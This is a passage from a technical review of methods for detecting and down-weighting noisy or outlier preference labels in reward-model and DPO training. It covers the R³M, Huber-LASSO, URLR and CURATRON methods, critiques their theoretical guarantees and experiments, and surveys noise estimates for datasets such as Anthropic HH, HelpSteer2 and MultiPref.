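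NVIDIA has used a similar rule by hand. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the three most similar ratings for each pair, "to avoid interference by outliers", as does HelpSteer3-Preference. This filter raised weighted Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs. The team takes this as a sign that removing outliers works. But removing the ratings furthest from the rest would raise agreement even if every annotator had rated at random, so the rise does not show that the discarded ratings were errors.

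### Where real datasets fall

Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, often called HH, has no overlap. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers produced the data by chatting with a model. At each turn, the crowdworker picked one of two responses and continued the conversation with it, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. Since the prompt is the conversation so far, every comparison has a new prompt and one judge. The batches described add up to about 162,000 comparisons, and their cyclic dimension is 0 unless some exchanges happen to repeat. The labels still have problems, which Anthropic's own researchers could find only by judging the same pairs again. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

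MultiPref has overlapping comparisons. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports that two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each pair. The version used in that paper has 9,413 pairs for 5,323 prompts, or fewer than two pairs per prompt on average, so nearly all the overlap must come from the repeated labels. Two pairs that share a response, such as A–B and B–C, make A and C comparable but don't form a loop, so a label on one pair can't contradict a label on the other.

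Whether HelpSteer2 has enough overlapping comparisons depends on the release. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of two responses per prompt from at least three annotators, and recruited two more if the first three disagreed strongly. The same disagreement filter then removed about 10% of the samples, and together with other quality checks it excluded about half of all annotations. Anyone who turns the combined ratings into preferences has one label per pair and a dimension of 0. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual annotations, including those for samples left out of the original release, which brings the total to about 12,000 pairs. However, the extra annotators saw only contested samples, so a 4–1 split can occur only on those. A filter set at λ = 1.5 would therefore keep the lone dissenter on every ordinary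 pair but delete some on the contested ones.

In the Reddit TL;DR data, people choose between two summaries of a post. Most of the comparisons have a single label, but Halpern and colleagues extracted 3,217 pairs with at least two labels.

| Data | Labels per pair | Cyclic dimension from repeated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 1 | 0 |
| HelpSteer2, combined ratings | 1 | 0 |
| HelpSteer2, individual annotations | 3.4 on average | about 29,000 |
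| MultiPref | 4 | about 28,000 |
| TL;DR, pairs with several labels | 7.6 on average | about 21,000 |

The same penalty would affect these datasets differently. Halpern and colleagues put the average majority at 63% of annotators for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 84% for the TL;DR pairs, which corresponds to 2p values of 1.26, 1.48 and 1.68. At λ = 1.5, a comparison with an average-sized majority would therefore lose its dissenting labels in the TL;DR data but not in the other two datasets.

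The formula assumes that annotators judged each pair separately, so it overstates how much checking a ranked list allows. Someone who ranks nine responses produces 36 comparisons, and the formula gives a dimension of 28. But a ranking never contains a loop of preferences, so none of the 36 can contradict the others. If the annotator misread the instructions and ranked the whole list in reverse, the comparisons would still be consistent with each other.

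Scores cause the same problem, because the differences between one person's ratings always cancel around a loop: (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0. *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in NVIDIA's series, had annotators rate each response separately because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. It had four responses per prompt but only one annotator for each, so the six comparisons derived from the four ratings can't be used to check any of them.

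With lists from several people, loops can appear, but only where the people disagree. PersonalLLM, a synthetic dataset that Halpern and colleagues also used, has eight responses for each of its 9,402 training prompts, which gives 28 pairs per prompt, and uses ten reward models as annotators. If one annotator's list is bad, many of its 28 comparisons are bad together. That breaks the assumption of rare, scattered errors, so it makes more sense to give an outlier variable to each list than to each comparison.

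Ranking the models that wrote the responses can provide overlap when the responses themselves have none, but flags from that ranking are no basis for deleting labels on responses. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, ranks models this way for evaluation. Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so the dimension is nearly 1.7 million. But a vote for a weak model over a strong one may be correct, because the weak model sometimes writes the better answer.

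Sun and colleagues favour another change, asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. This would join separate parts of the graph, although only comparisons after the first between two parts would close a loop and add to the dimension. Reward models can also link separate pairs through similarities in their text, but this requires putting the outlier variables inside the network. For an item-level ranking, the most direct remedy is to pay for repeated labels on a random sample of pairs.

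### CURATRON and its corruption bound

Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024), in *CURATRON*, offer another way to find corrupted comparisons when there are many responses to one prompt. It works on a square table with a row and a column for each response:

1. For each pair of responses i and j, take the share of annotators who prefer i, and enter its log-odds in row i, column j.
2. If nobody compared some pairs, estimate those entries from the pattern in the rest of the table.
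3. Split the table into a low-rank part and a sparse part that is zero almost everywhere.
4. Convert the low-rank part back to preference shares, and rank the responses by how many others each one beats.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each entry in a clean table is r(i) − r(j), so a single list of scores generates the whole table. The table therefore has rank 2 (every row is a combination of the same two rows). A corrupted entry doesn't fit this pattern and should appear in the sparse part. The sparse part serves the same purpose as the outlier variables, but it has one entry for each pair instead of one variable for each label.

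Rank 2 is a weaker requirement than a common ranking, and the difference matters when there are few responses. Each entry in the table is the negative of its mirror image, so any table for three responses has rank at most 2. Even a perfect cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, would pass as clean. In general, the rank-2 requirement gives (n−2)(n−3)/2 independent checks for n responses, compared with (n−1)(n−2)/2 for the cyclic component. For four responses, that is one check instead of three.

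The method comes with a guarantee, provided that the corruption affects fewer than

n / (512 μ² r)

entries in any row. Here n is the number of responses, r is the rank, which is 2, and μ measures how unevenly the table's pattern is spread across the responses. By definition μ is at least 1, so the limit is at most n/1024. With five responses to a prompt, the guarantee allows fewer than 0.005 corrupted entries per row, which means none. To allow even one, there would have to be at least 1,025 responses to the same prompt, which make 524,800 pairs. If the scores are evenly spaced, μ² is close to 2 and the requirement roughly doubles.

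Under the Bradley–Terry model, Nguyen and colleagues' formula for μ always gives at least √(n/2). By that formula, the limit is 1/512 or less for every n, so the guarantee never covers even one corrupted comparison. The theorem also requires more than a million labels on each pair, even with the most favorable values for its other constants.

The method worked in the team's tests even though its guarantee did not cover them. The team took 15 responses to a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii and used a ranking by GPT-4 Turbo to set the true scores. After they corrupted 10% of the 105 comparisons, the method recovered the original table without error. But they had calculated the clean table directly from the scores, without simulating individual votes. Real votes would add some random variation to nearly every entry, and a sparse component cannot account for that because it can change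 only a few entries. If four annotators all preferred the same response in a pair, the log-odds for that pair would also be infinite.

Their larger test used 80 prompts, each with responses from up to 34 models. They added five dismissive replies to each prompt, such as refusing to spend time on the question, and rigged the comparisons so that these replies ranked at the top. A language model fine-tuned on the original data won 8.2% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The same model won none when fine-tuned on the corrupted data and 10.8% when fine-tuned on the recovered data. The original preferences came from GPT-4's ratings of the responses, because the team knew of no public dataset in which several judges had compared the responses to each prompt.

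## Putting the outlier term inside the reward model

Most preference datasets have one pair and one label per prompt, so a separate ranking of the responses can't find any errors in them. A reward model sometimes can, because it calculates scores from the text instead of fitting a free score to each response. Training on one pair therefore changes its predictions for similar pairs under other prompts, and those predictions can conflict with the recorded labels.

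### How one pair can contradict another

Fu, Hospedales and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels*, used this idea to predict how interesting a picture is, or how shiny a shoe looks. Their method is called unified robust learning to rank, or URLR. It describes each image by a list of measured features, x, and models a comparison of images i and j as

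Y = β·x(i) − β·x(j) + γ + ε.

This is the Huber-LASSO model, except that the score θ(i) is now β·x(i), a weighted sum of the image's features. All images share the weights β.

Suppose five prompts each have one pair of responses, and only one response in each pair cites a source. If citing a source is the only feature, and four of the five annotators preferred the response with the source, the least-squares weight is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The four agreeing labels have residuals of 0.4, and the fifth has a residual of −1.6. Five votes on a single pair would give the same residuals, so a penalty of 1 flags the fifth label even though nobody else judged that pair.

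The fifth annotator may have been right, for instance because the source was made up. A model with a feature for made-up sources might not flag the label. The choice of features therefore determines which pairs count as evidence about each other, and a label can look like an outlier simply because the model lacks the feature that explains it.

Using shared features also changes the number of independent checks on the labels. If each response has its own score, 1,000 unconnected pairs provide no checks. With 20 shared features, the same pairs normally provide 1,000 − 20 = 980, and a label's average leverage (its pull on its own prediction) is 20/1,000. But with 1,000 or more features that vary independently, the weights can reproduce every label exactly, so there are again no checks.

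Fu and colleagues say that majority voting typically requires five to ten labels per pair. Their method, URLR, can work with one. It can also flag a label that most of a pair's annotators support, if comparisons of other pairs contradict it.

They acknowledge that an outlier is not necessarily a mistake. In one of their examples, annotators say whether Cookie Monster or the Monkey King is more interesting. If most of them grew up with *Sesame Street*, someone who knows *Journey to the West* and picks the Monkey King is an outlier. The method learns the consensus view and uses shared features to apply it to pairs that only one person has judged.

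### The R³M objective and training loop

Bukharin and colleagues put the outlier variables into a neural reward model, in a method they call R³M. If m is the margin of a label, the model gives that label the probability σ(m + γ) instead of σ(m). A positive γ accounts for a label that the scores contradict. Training minimises the average over all n labels of

−log σ(m + γ) + λ|γ|

by adjusting both the network and the outlier variables. (The paper's formula for the whole dataset puts the penalty outside the average, which would make the equivalent λ n times smaller. Its update rule and its reported settings use the scale given here.)

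For a fixed margin, the best γ has a simple formula. Increasing γ reduces the log loss at a rate of 1 − σ(m + γ) and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. If 1 − σ(m) is no more than λ, increasing γ from zero never pays. Otherwise γ grows until σ(m + γ) = 1 − λ, which gives

γ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0}.

It is never negative, since a negative value would make the label less probable and incur the penalty as well.

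The training loop adds one line to ordinary reward-model training:

1. Take a batch of labels, score both responses in each pair, and compute the margins.
2. Calculate γ for each label from the formula.
3. Hold γ fixed and take a gradient step on −log σ(m + γ) to update the network.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

The program doesn't have to store γ between batches because it can recalculate γ from the current margin, which adds negligible overhead. Bukharin and colleagues also prove an accuracy guarantee that holds when the share of bad labels shrinks as the dataset grows.

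### What the outlier variable does to a label

The formula flags a label when the model gives it a probability below 1 − λ. A label's upward pull on its margin is usually 1 − σ(m). Under R³M it becomes 1 − σ(m + γ), which equals λ for every flagged label, no matter how strongly the scores contradict it. The pull of any label is therefore the smaller of 1 − σ(m) and λ.

Huber's loss caps the gradient of a squared error in the same way, but a cap matters much less here because the log loss's gradient with respect to the reward difference never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

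| λ | Flags a label if its probability is below | Margin at that point | Pull at a margin of −3 | Share of normal pull kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no cap | – | – | 0.95 | 100% |
| 0.85 | 15% | −1.73 | 0.85 | 89% |
| 0.75 | 25% | −1.10 | 0.75 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2.20 | 0.10 | 10% |

At λ = 0.75, a label to which the model assigns a very low probability keeps at least three-quarters of its pull. An unflagged label with a margin of 3 has a pull of about 0.05, so the bad label still pulls roughly 16 times as hard, compared with 20 times in ordinary training.

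At λ = 0.1 the cap is strong, but a flag no longer indicates a suspected error. Even if the model gives a label a probability of 85%, the method flags it and cuts its influence on training from 0.15 to 0.10. An untrained reward model scores all responses about equally, so it gives every label a probability of about 50%. Any λ below 0.5 therefore flags the entire dataset at the first step.

A low λ also distorts the model's estimates when annotators honestly disagree. If the model cannot tell 100 pairs apart, and 80 labels favour one kind of response while 20 favour the other, ordinary training settles on a probability of 80% for the majority's choice. The result is the same at λ = 0.85, because the model gives the dissenting labels a probability of 20%, which is above the 15% threshold. Below λ = 0.8, the method flags the 20 dissenting labels, and the fit settles where 80 × (1 − p) = 20 ×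 λ. The probability p is then 81% at λ = 0.75 and 97.5% at λ = 0.1, even if every annotator was careful.

R³M therefore limits the influence of labels but never deletes them. Someone who wants a cleaned dataset has to decide separately what to do with the flagged labels. That decision has a much larger effect than the cap, at least for λ between 0.75 and 0.85.

### The version for direct preference optimisation

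Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model, using the assistant's own probabilities to score responses. If π is the probability that the assistant gives a response and π₀ is that probability before preference training, the score is β log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt and so cancels out of the margin. The constant β controls how strongly training holds the assistant to its starting behaviour.

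R³M-DPO puts this margin into the same objective. The update formula and the cap are unchanged, but the threshold also depends on β. At λ = 0.75, the method flags a label when its margin falls below −1.10. With β = 0.5, this happens when the odds of the rejected response against the chosen one have risen more than ninefold since the start of training. With β = 0.1, they must have risen more than about 59,000-fold. A 59,000-fold rise is less extreme than it sounds for responses of hundreds of words, but the difference in thresholds means that the share of a dataset flagged at the same λ can vary widely with β.

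Every margin is zero at the start of DPO, so with λ above 0.5 nothing gets flagged at first.

### Tests on simulated robots

Bukharin and colleagues first tested R³M in 2024 on three simulated robots called HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. The simulator supplies a true reward for each movement, which made it possible to generate preference labels and corrupt them in three ways:

- Stochastic noise draws each label at random, with odds that depend on the difference in true reward. A temperature setting brings the odds closer to even.
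- Myopic noise gives too much weight to the most recent part of a movement, as a short-sighted judge might.
- Irrational noise reverses the labels on the pairs with the largest true differences in each batch.

A small network with two hidden layers of 64 units learned a reward from these labels, and the robot then trained on that reward. A result of 1 means the robot did as well as one trained on the true reward. Each result is an average of ten runs.

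R³M beat ordinary training in 26 of the 27 combinations of robot, noise type and noise level. Irrational noise is the closest to the sparse-outlier assumption, since the bad labels are few and clearly wrong:

| Robot | Method | 6.25% of labels reversed | 12.5% reversed | 25% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | ordinary | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| HalfCheetah | R³M | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
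| Ant | ordinary | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Ant | R³M | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | ordinary | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | R³M | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The gains are modest, and at 25% neither method produced a usable robot. The runs also varied a lot. Hopper's 0.29, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.43.

Some of the largest gains came with stochastic noise. At a temperature of 2, R³M raised the result on Hopper from 0.41 to 0.65 and on Ant from 0.67 to 0.85. But stochastic noise is the Bradley–Terry model with rescaled scores, so it contains no outliers, and the ordinary log loss is already the right loss for it. R³M must have helped there for some other reason, perhaps because limiting each label's influence makes training steadier.

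The team's chosen settings suggest the same. They tried nine values of λ, from 0.1 to 0.9, and in 15 of the 27 cases the best value was below 0.5, where the method flags labels that the model agrees with. In seven cases it was 0.1. In those cases R³M was working more as a different loss function than as an error detector.

Part of R³M's lead may come from the search for settings. The team chose each method's settings by how well the resulting robot performed, the same measure they reported, and R³M had nine times as many combinations to choose from.

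Even so, the flags were somewhat informative. The team checked one noise level for each noise type and found a much higher share of corrupted labels among flagged labels than among unflagged ones.

### Tests on Llama-2

For the language tests, the team used R³M-DPO to train Llama-2 7B on two human-labeled datasets that may already have contained errors: Anthropic's HH dialogue data and the Reddit TL;DR summaries. After one pass over the labels, they compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training, using 800 held-out prompts per task. Claude 3 Sonnet judged each pair in both orders, and a response won only if Claude preferred it both times.

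| Method | Dialogue, wins | Summaries, wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO with dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network) | 61.9% | 53.9% |
| SLiC-HF, an alternative loss | 62.3% | 58.4% |
| Two-pass filtering | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| R³M-DPO | 64.1% | 62.1% |

R³M-DPO won on about 34 more dialogue prompts than DPO did, and on about 35 more summaries. With 800 prompts per task, the standard error of the difference between two win rates is about 2.4 points if the results are independent. Each gap is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but could be chance. All methods used the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison might be more precise, but the paper reports only totals.

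The win rates also leave out losses. The paper's other measure, the winning score, is wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, plus one. On dialogue, R³M-DPO scored 1.526 and DPO scored 1.487. On summaries, the scores were 1.510 and 1.487. Together with the win rates, the summary scores imply that R³M-DPO lost 11.1% of comparisons and DPO lost 9.0%, so counting losses removes about half of R³M-DPO's advantage in summary wins.

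R³M flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. The team takes this as evidence that both datasets contain bad labels and that the method reduces the harm they do. For dialogue, the effect is probably too small to have added four points to the win rate, unless the method flagged many more labels earlier in training. The lowest λ the team tried was 0.75, at which a flagged label's pull falls by at most 0.25. If 1.2% of labels lose that much, the average pull per label falls by at most 0.003, which is small next to the average of 0.5 at the start of DPO. The case is better for summaries, where the team tried values down to 0.65, which could reduce the average pull by up to 0.04.

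The flagged shares are also a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* applied Cleanlab, a tool for finding mislabelled data, to the HH dataset and flagged 39% of it. That analysis treated every response as a separate example, so the 39% isn't strictly comparable with the 1.2%, but the gap has more to do with the methods and their thresholds than with the annotators.

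Two-pass filtering is a useful comparison because it deletes labels. It trains a DPO model on all the data, removes the pairs whose margin is below a threshold, and trains a second model on the rest, which doubles the training compute. On summaries it beat R³M-DPO by about four prompts in 800. On dialogue it did worse than plain DPO by nearly five points. Deleting labels can apparently do as much harm as good, even when the margins come from a model trained on the same data.

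The team also used Claude 3 to judge a sample of the training pairs, and its judgments matched the annotators' labels less often on flagged labels than on unflagged ones. That supports the idea that the flags are not random, but it doesn't show that the flagged labels are wrong, because an AI judge would also disagree more often with labels on close pairs and with unusual but considered preferences. In another test, the team reversed a share of the labels at random. R³M-DPO had a higher winning score than DPO at every share they tried, with a larger advantage on summaries.

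### What later papers found

Later comparisons of robust training methods have mostly left R³M out. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) both compare their methods with DPO and several robust variants. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* tests 15 denoising methods besides its own, and *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests 20. None of the four papers includes R³M in its comparisons or checks the Llama-2 results.

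The closest thing to a retest is a simulation by Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They gave each label an outlier variable with a penalty like R³M's, in a model whose scores are weighted sums of features, and chose the penalty with which the model best predicted clean labels. When they reversed 5% or 10% of labels, all on clear-cut pairs, the method flagged 99% of the reversed labels but also 35% of the correct ones, so only about one flag in five was right. A method that discarded the worst-fitting labels flagged 94% of the reversed labels, and 95% of its flags were right.

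This result fits the capped-influence view. The penalty λ that gives the best predictions can be far too low to flag bad labels reliably. Someone who tunes λ on validation accuracy and then deletes everything flagged could discard a third of the good data.

In the same simulation, with 10% to 40% of labels reversed at random, the cap cut the error in the feature weights from 0.63 to 0.39. Nearly all of that improvement came from correcting the overall size of the weights. The angle between the true and fitted weights, which determines how the model ranks responses, barely changed, from 0.383 to 0.377. When all the label errors were on clear-cut pairs, the cap reduced the angle from 0.150 to 0.121, but discarding the worst-fitting labels reduced it to 0.095.

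Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on about 20,000 comparisons with up to 30% of the labels reversed. Detection was much harder than in their simulation, where their method found 95% of the reversed labels and flagged under 1% of the correct ones. With the language model, it found about 30% and flagged 11–13% of the correct ones. They didn't include R³M, but it relies on the same kind of margins, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better.

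### When the model has learned the errors

The model used to judge a label has usually been trained on that label. This is a mild problem in a least-squares ranking, but it can be much worse in a large network.

R³M adds a penalty of λ for each unit of an outlier variable but no penalty for changing the network's weights. If the network can raise the margin of one bad label without worsening its other predictions, doing so lowers the total loss more than raising the outlier variable would. The bad label then ends up with a high margin and an outlier variable of zero. A network that can do this for every label, and trains for long enough, will flag nothing, as happens with separate scores on unconnected pairs.

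The cap slows this memorisation, but not by much at the settings used for language models. If a bad label starts at a margin of −3 and only its own gradient changes that margin, the margin takes 2% longer to reach zero at λ = 0.85 than in ordinary training, and 9% longer at λ = 0.75. At λ = 0.1 it takes more than seven times as long, but that setting also slows the learning of many good labels.

It is less clear how readily reward models memorise bad labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that ordinary training forces them to. If a share ρ of labels on some kind of example is wrong, the expected loss is (1 − ρ) times the loss on correct labels plus ρ times the loss on wrong ones, so minimising it means fitting both. But that formula alone doesn't imply memorisation. If 20% of labels are wrong and the true answer is certain, the expected log loss is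 lowest when the model gives the right answer a probability of 80%. To memorise the errors, the network must be able to distinguish individual examples, and it usually needs several passes over the data.

Pan and colleagues trained reward models for up to 600 passes on ratings with simulated noise. On the HelpSteer data, ordinary training gave an R² of −0.19 on clean test ratings, which is worse than predicting the average rating for every response. They attribute this to memorised noise, but their simulated errors depended on the response, so some of the damage could come from a systematic bias that the model learned as a general rule.

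Other results are more reassuring. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B for five passes with half of the labels replaced by arbitrary ones. The model still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a standard test on new pairs where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.532 when all the labels were random. It evidently still captured the general pattern after five passes over very noisy data. But a model can predict new pairs well and still have memorised many bad training labels, which a filter can no longer find.

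Bad labels affect the flags even without memorisation, because they shrink the margins. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped random labels in HH and trained two reward models on the data. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average margin of the 86-million-parameter model, and swapping 33% halved that of the 2-billion-parameter model. At λ = 0.85, R³M would flag a bad label that had a margin of −2 in a cleaner dataset. If more bad labels halved that margin to −1, R³M would miss the label at both λ = 0.85 and λ = 0.75. A fixed λ can therefore miss a larger share of the bad labels when there are more of them.

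Longer training has the opposite effect on labels that the network has not memorised. Luo and colleagues point out that margins grow as the model becomes more confident, so a fixed λ flags more labels even if the model ranks every pair as before. To correct this, they divide the margins by a measure of the margins' spread before deciding what to flag. In their language-model test, a second pass over the data made the flags more accurate, so stopping as early as possible isn't always best for detection.

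R³M-DPO avoids part of the circularity by training in a single pass. It calculates each label's outlier variable before the network has trained on that label, so the network cannot have memorised it yet. But the model's margins are near zero during the first few batches, so at λ = 0.85 or 0.75 none of those labels will be flagged, correct or not. Anyone who wants a usable list of flags has to score the whole dataset again after the model has trained on every label.

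A better approach is to split the data into, say, five parts, train five models that each leave out one part, and use each model to score the part it didn't see. Pairs that share a prompt or a conversation should stay in the same part. This takes four times as much training as a single model on all the data, since each of the five uses 80% of it. No label can then influence whether it is flagged, but all five models will still learn any error that many annotators share.

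## How many bad labels the methods tolerate, and how to set the penalty

The right penalty depends on how many labels are bad. If 2% of labels are wrong and the filter flags 20%, at least 90% of the flagged labels are correct. Flagging too few leaves bad labels in the data, at least 90% of them if the filter flags 2% when 20% are wrong. Huber-LASSO and R³M both have theorems about how much corruption they can handle, but these theorems are little help with real preference labels.

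### When Huber-LASSO finds exactly the bad labels

Xu and colleagues prove that Huber-LASSO can flag every bad label and no clean one if three conditions hold. The conditions use each label's fingerprint, which is the change in the cyclic component when that label changes. Let Ψ(S) be the table whose columns are the bad labels' fingerprints, Ψ(C) the same table for the clean labels, and l the cyclic dimension.

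1. The outliers are identifiable. The smallest eigenvalue of Ψ(S)ᵀΨ(S)/l is above zero, which means that no combination of changes to the bad labels would leave all the loops as they were.
2. Clean labels can't be mistaken for outliers. Approximate the fingerprint of any clean label as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the bad labels' fingerprints. The absolute weights must add up to at most 1 − η, for some η above zero. In symbols, ‖Ψ(C)ᵀΨ(S)(Ψ(S)ᵀΨ(S))⁻¹‖∞ ≤ 1 − η.
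3. The outliers are large. Each true outlier variable exceeds λh/l in absolute size, where h is a number that grows as the first condition comes closer to failing.

The penalty λ also has to be high enough for the ordinary noise. In a well-connected comparison graph, it must be at least about (2τ/η)√(log m), where τ is the standard deviation of that noise and m is the number of labels. With probability at least 1 − 2/m, the first two conditions then rule out false flags, and the third ensures that the method misses no bad labels. Xu and colleagues add that if the second condition fails, the chance of avoiding false flags is below one half.

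Suppose a single pair has k labels, b of them wrong. The weights in the second condition add up to b/(k − b), so the condition holds only if the wrong labels are a minority. With five labels, the sum is 1/4 for one error, 2/3 for two and 3/2 for three. The first condition fails only when all five are wrong, because a change in the scores can then absorb the errors. For three responses with each pair compared once, the weight is exactly 1, so when the three labels form a cycle, the method can't tell which one is wrong.

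Xu and colleagues point out that the second condition is easy to satisfy when annotators compare random pairs from one large pool. But a preference dataset usually consists of thousands of tiny separate graphs, and the condition has to hold in each one.

The requirement on size is harder to meet. Suppose there are 1,000 labels of +1 or −1, and careful annotators split 73 to 27 on a typical pair. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.89, and the theorem requires a penalty of at least 4.6, even with η at its maximum of 1. But if every pair has the same number of labels, no residual can reach 3, so a penalty that large flags no labels and the guarantee of no false flags holds trivially.

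Reversing a ±1 label changes it by 2. In a well-connected graph, the third condition requires this change to exceed roughly 4τ√(log m), or 10.5τ for 1,000 labels. The noise τ must therefore be below 0.19, so careful annotators must agree about 99% of the time on every pair, and even more often for larger datasets.

### A simulation without honest variation

The method does much better in Xu and colleagues' simulation than the theorem would suggest. They put 16 items in a random order, drew pairs at random, labelled each pair according to the true order, and then reversed a random share of the labels. They measured detection by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the method flags a randomly chosen bad label before a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results are averages over 20 runs:

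| Labels reversed | AUC, 1,000 comparisons | AUC, 5,000 comparisons | Clean labels flagged before an average bad one, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.996 | 0.999 | 3 |
| 30% | 0.983 | 0.998 | 12 |
| 40% | 0.903 | 0.984 | 58 |
| 45% | 0.782 | 0.933 | 120 |
| 50% | 0.503 | 0.501 | 249 |

These figures are for the LASSO, and Linearized Bregman Iteration did about equally well. When 50% of the labels are bad, they carry no information about the order, so no method could do better than chance.

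The data behind this table were easier to rank than most preference data, so the table doesn't show that Huber-LASSO would tolerate 30% or 40% corruption in preference data. Sixteen items form only 120 pairs, so 1,000 comparisons give each pair about eight labels and each item about 125 comparisons. Most preference datasets have one label per pair. The clean labels also always followed the true order, even for items next to each other in the ranking, so every label that contradicted the order was an error.

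Honest disagreement among annotators limits how well the method can detect slips. Suppose every pair has a true score difference of d, annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, and slips then reverse some share of the labels at random. All labels favoring the weaker response have the same residual, whether they come from a slip or an honest choice. A slip favors the weaker response with probability σ(d), and a clean label does so with probability 1 − σ(d). With ties counted as half, the AUC is σ(d), which is 0.73 for a difference of 1, 0.88 for 2 and 0.95 for 3. This holds for any slip rate below 50%, and collecting more labels doesn't help. When differences vary between pairs, the method can also use the size of the score difference, but it still can't separate a slip from an honest choice of the weaker response on the same pair.

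### What R³M's theorem proves

Bukharin and colleagues state in their abstract that R³M can learn the true reward and identify the outliers, provided that the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. If that number grew as n^(2/3), where n is the total number of labels, a dataset of 100,000 labels could have about 2,150 bad ones (2.2%), and a dataset of a million could have 10,000 (1%). At a fixed corruption rate of 25%, the number of bad labels would grow in proportion to the dataset, from 25,000 to 250,000.

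In their robot experiments, Bukharin and colleagues used n^(2/3) as the highest level of irrational noise, but applied it separately to each batch of 64 labels. Since 64^(2/3) is 16, they reversed a quarter of the labels at that level however large the dataset was, which is outside the theorem's condition. Other theory does allow a fixed share of corrupted comparisons, including *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025).

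The theorem gives every response its own score. If b is the number of bad labels and K the number of scores, it says that the mean squared error of the margins, plus the mean squared error of the outlier variables, is at most

c × (4b/n + C₀K/n),

where c and C₀ are constants. The theorem sets the penalty at λ = 1/n.

At that penalty, R³M is the same as ordinary training. The paper doesn't mention this, but it follows from its formulas. The objective is the average log loss over the n labels plus the sum of λ|γ| over those labels, where γ is a label's outlier variable. If we raise γ slightly from zero for a label with margin m, the average loss falls at a rate of (1 − σ(m))/n, while the penalty rises at a rate of λ = 1/n. Because 1 − σ(m) is always below 1, the objective increases. Making γ negative would increase both the loss and the penalty. So every outlier variable is zero, and the scores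 are those of an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit under the same limits on the scores.

The update rule gives the same answer. On its scale, the theorem's 1/n becomes 1, and log(1/λ − 1) tends to minus infinity as λ approaches 1, so the formula returns zero for any margin. The NeurIPS 2024 version by Bukharin and colleagues has the same objective and still sets λ = 1/n, so the argument applies there too. Their proof includes a lemma that the slope of the loss in any outlier variable is at most 1/n, and they choose the penalty to match that bound.

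The theorem is therefore a bound for ordinary training on slightly corrupted data. It doesn't show that outlier variables improve on ordinary training, or that R³M identifies the bad labels. If 2,150 of 100,000 labels have a true outlier variable of size 3, estimating zero for every label identifies no bad labels but still gives a mean squared error of only 0.19, because zero is correct for the other 97,850.

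The constant c also makes the bound very loose. It depends on how large the scores and outlier variables are allowed to be. Even if margins are limited to 1.4 and outlier variables to 1, the paper's formula makes c about 700. With 2,150 bad labels in 100,000, the bound on the mean squared margin error is then above 60, although any estimate within the same limits has an error of at most 8.

The bound is uninformative for another reason when each of n prompts appears once with its own pair of responses, as in the most common kind of preference dataset. There are then at least 2n scores to estimate from n labels, so K/n is at least 2 and the bound never shrinks, however much data there is. Bukharin and colleagues remark that corruption doesn't worsen the rate of learning as long as b is no larger than K. When K = 2n, that holds even if every label is wrong, because the bound is already uninformative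 on clean data.

They also remark that the result extends to scores that are weighted sums of features. The number of features should then replace K, and the bound can shrink because prompts share information. But with 20 features, the remark covers only 20 bad labels, however large the dataset is.

The theorem doesn't apply to the penalties used in R³M's experiments, which were between 0.1 and 0.9 on the update rule's scale. This doesn't undermine the experimental results, but it leaves them as the only evidence for R³M.

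### How many labels are bad in real datasets

Estimates of the noise rate in the same dataset can differ more than thirtyfold, mainly because they count different things. The highest come from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, which defines the noise rate as the share of examples flagged by Cleanlab. This tool compares each label with a classifier's predictions and flags the labels that the classifier confidently disagrees with.

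| Dataset | Source of labels | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.8% |
| Anthropic HH | people | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | an AI model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.6% |
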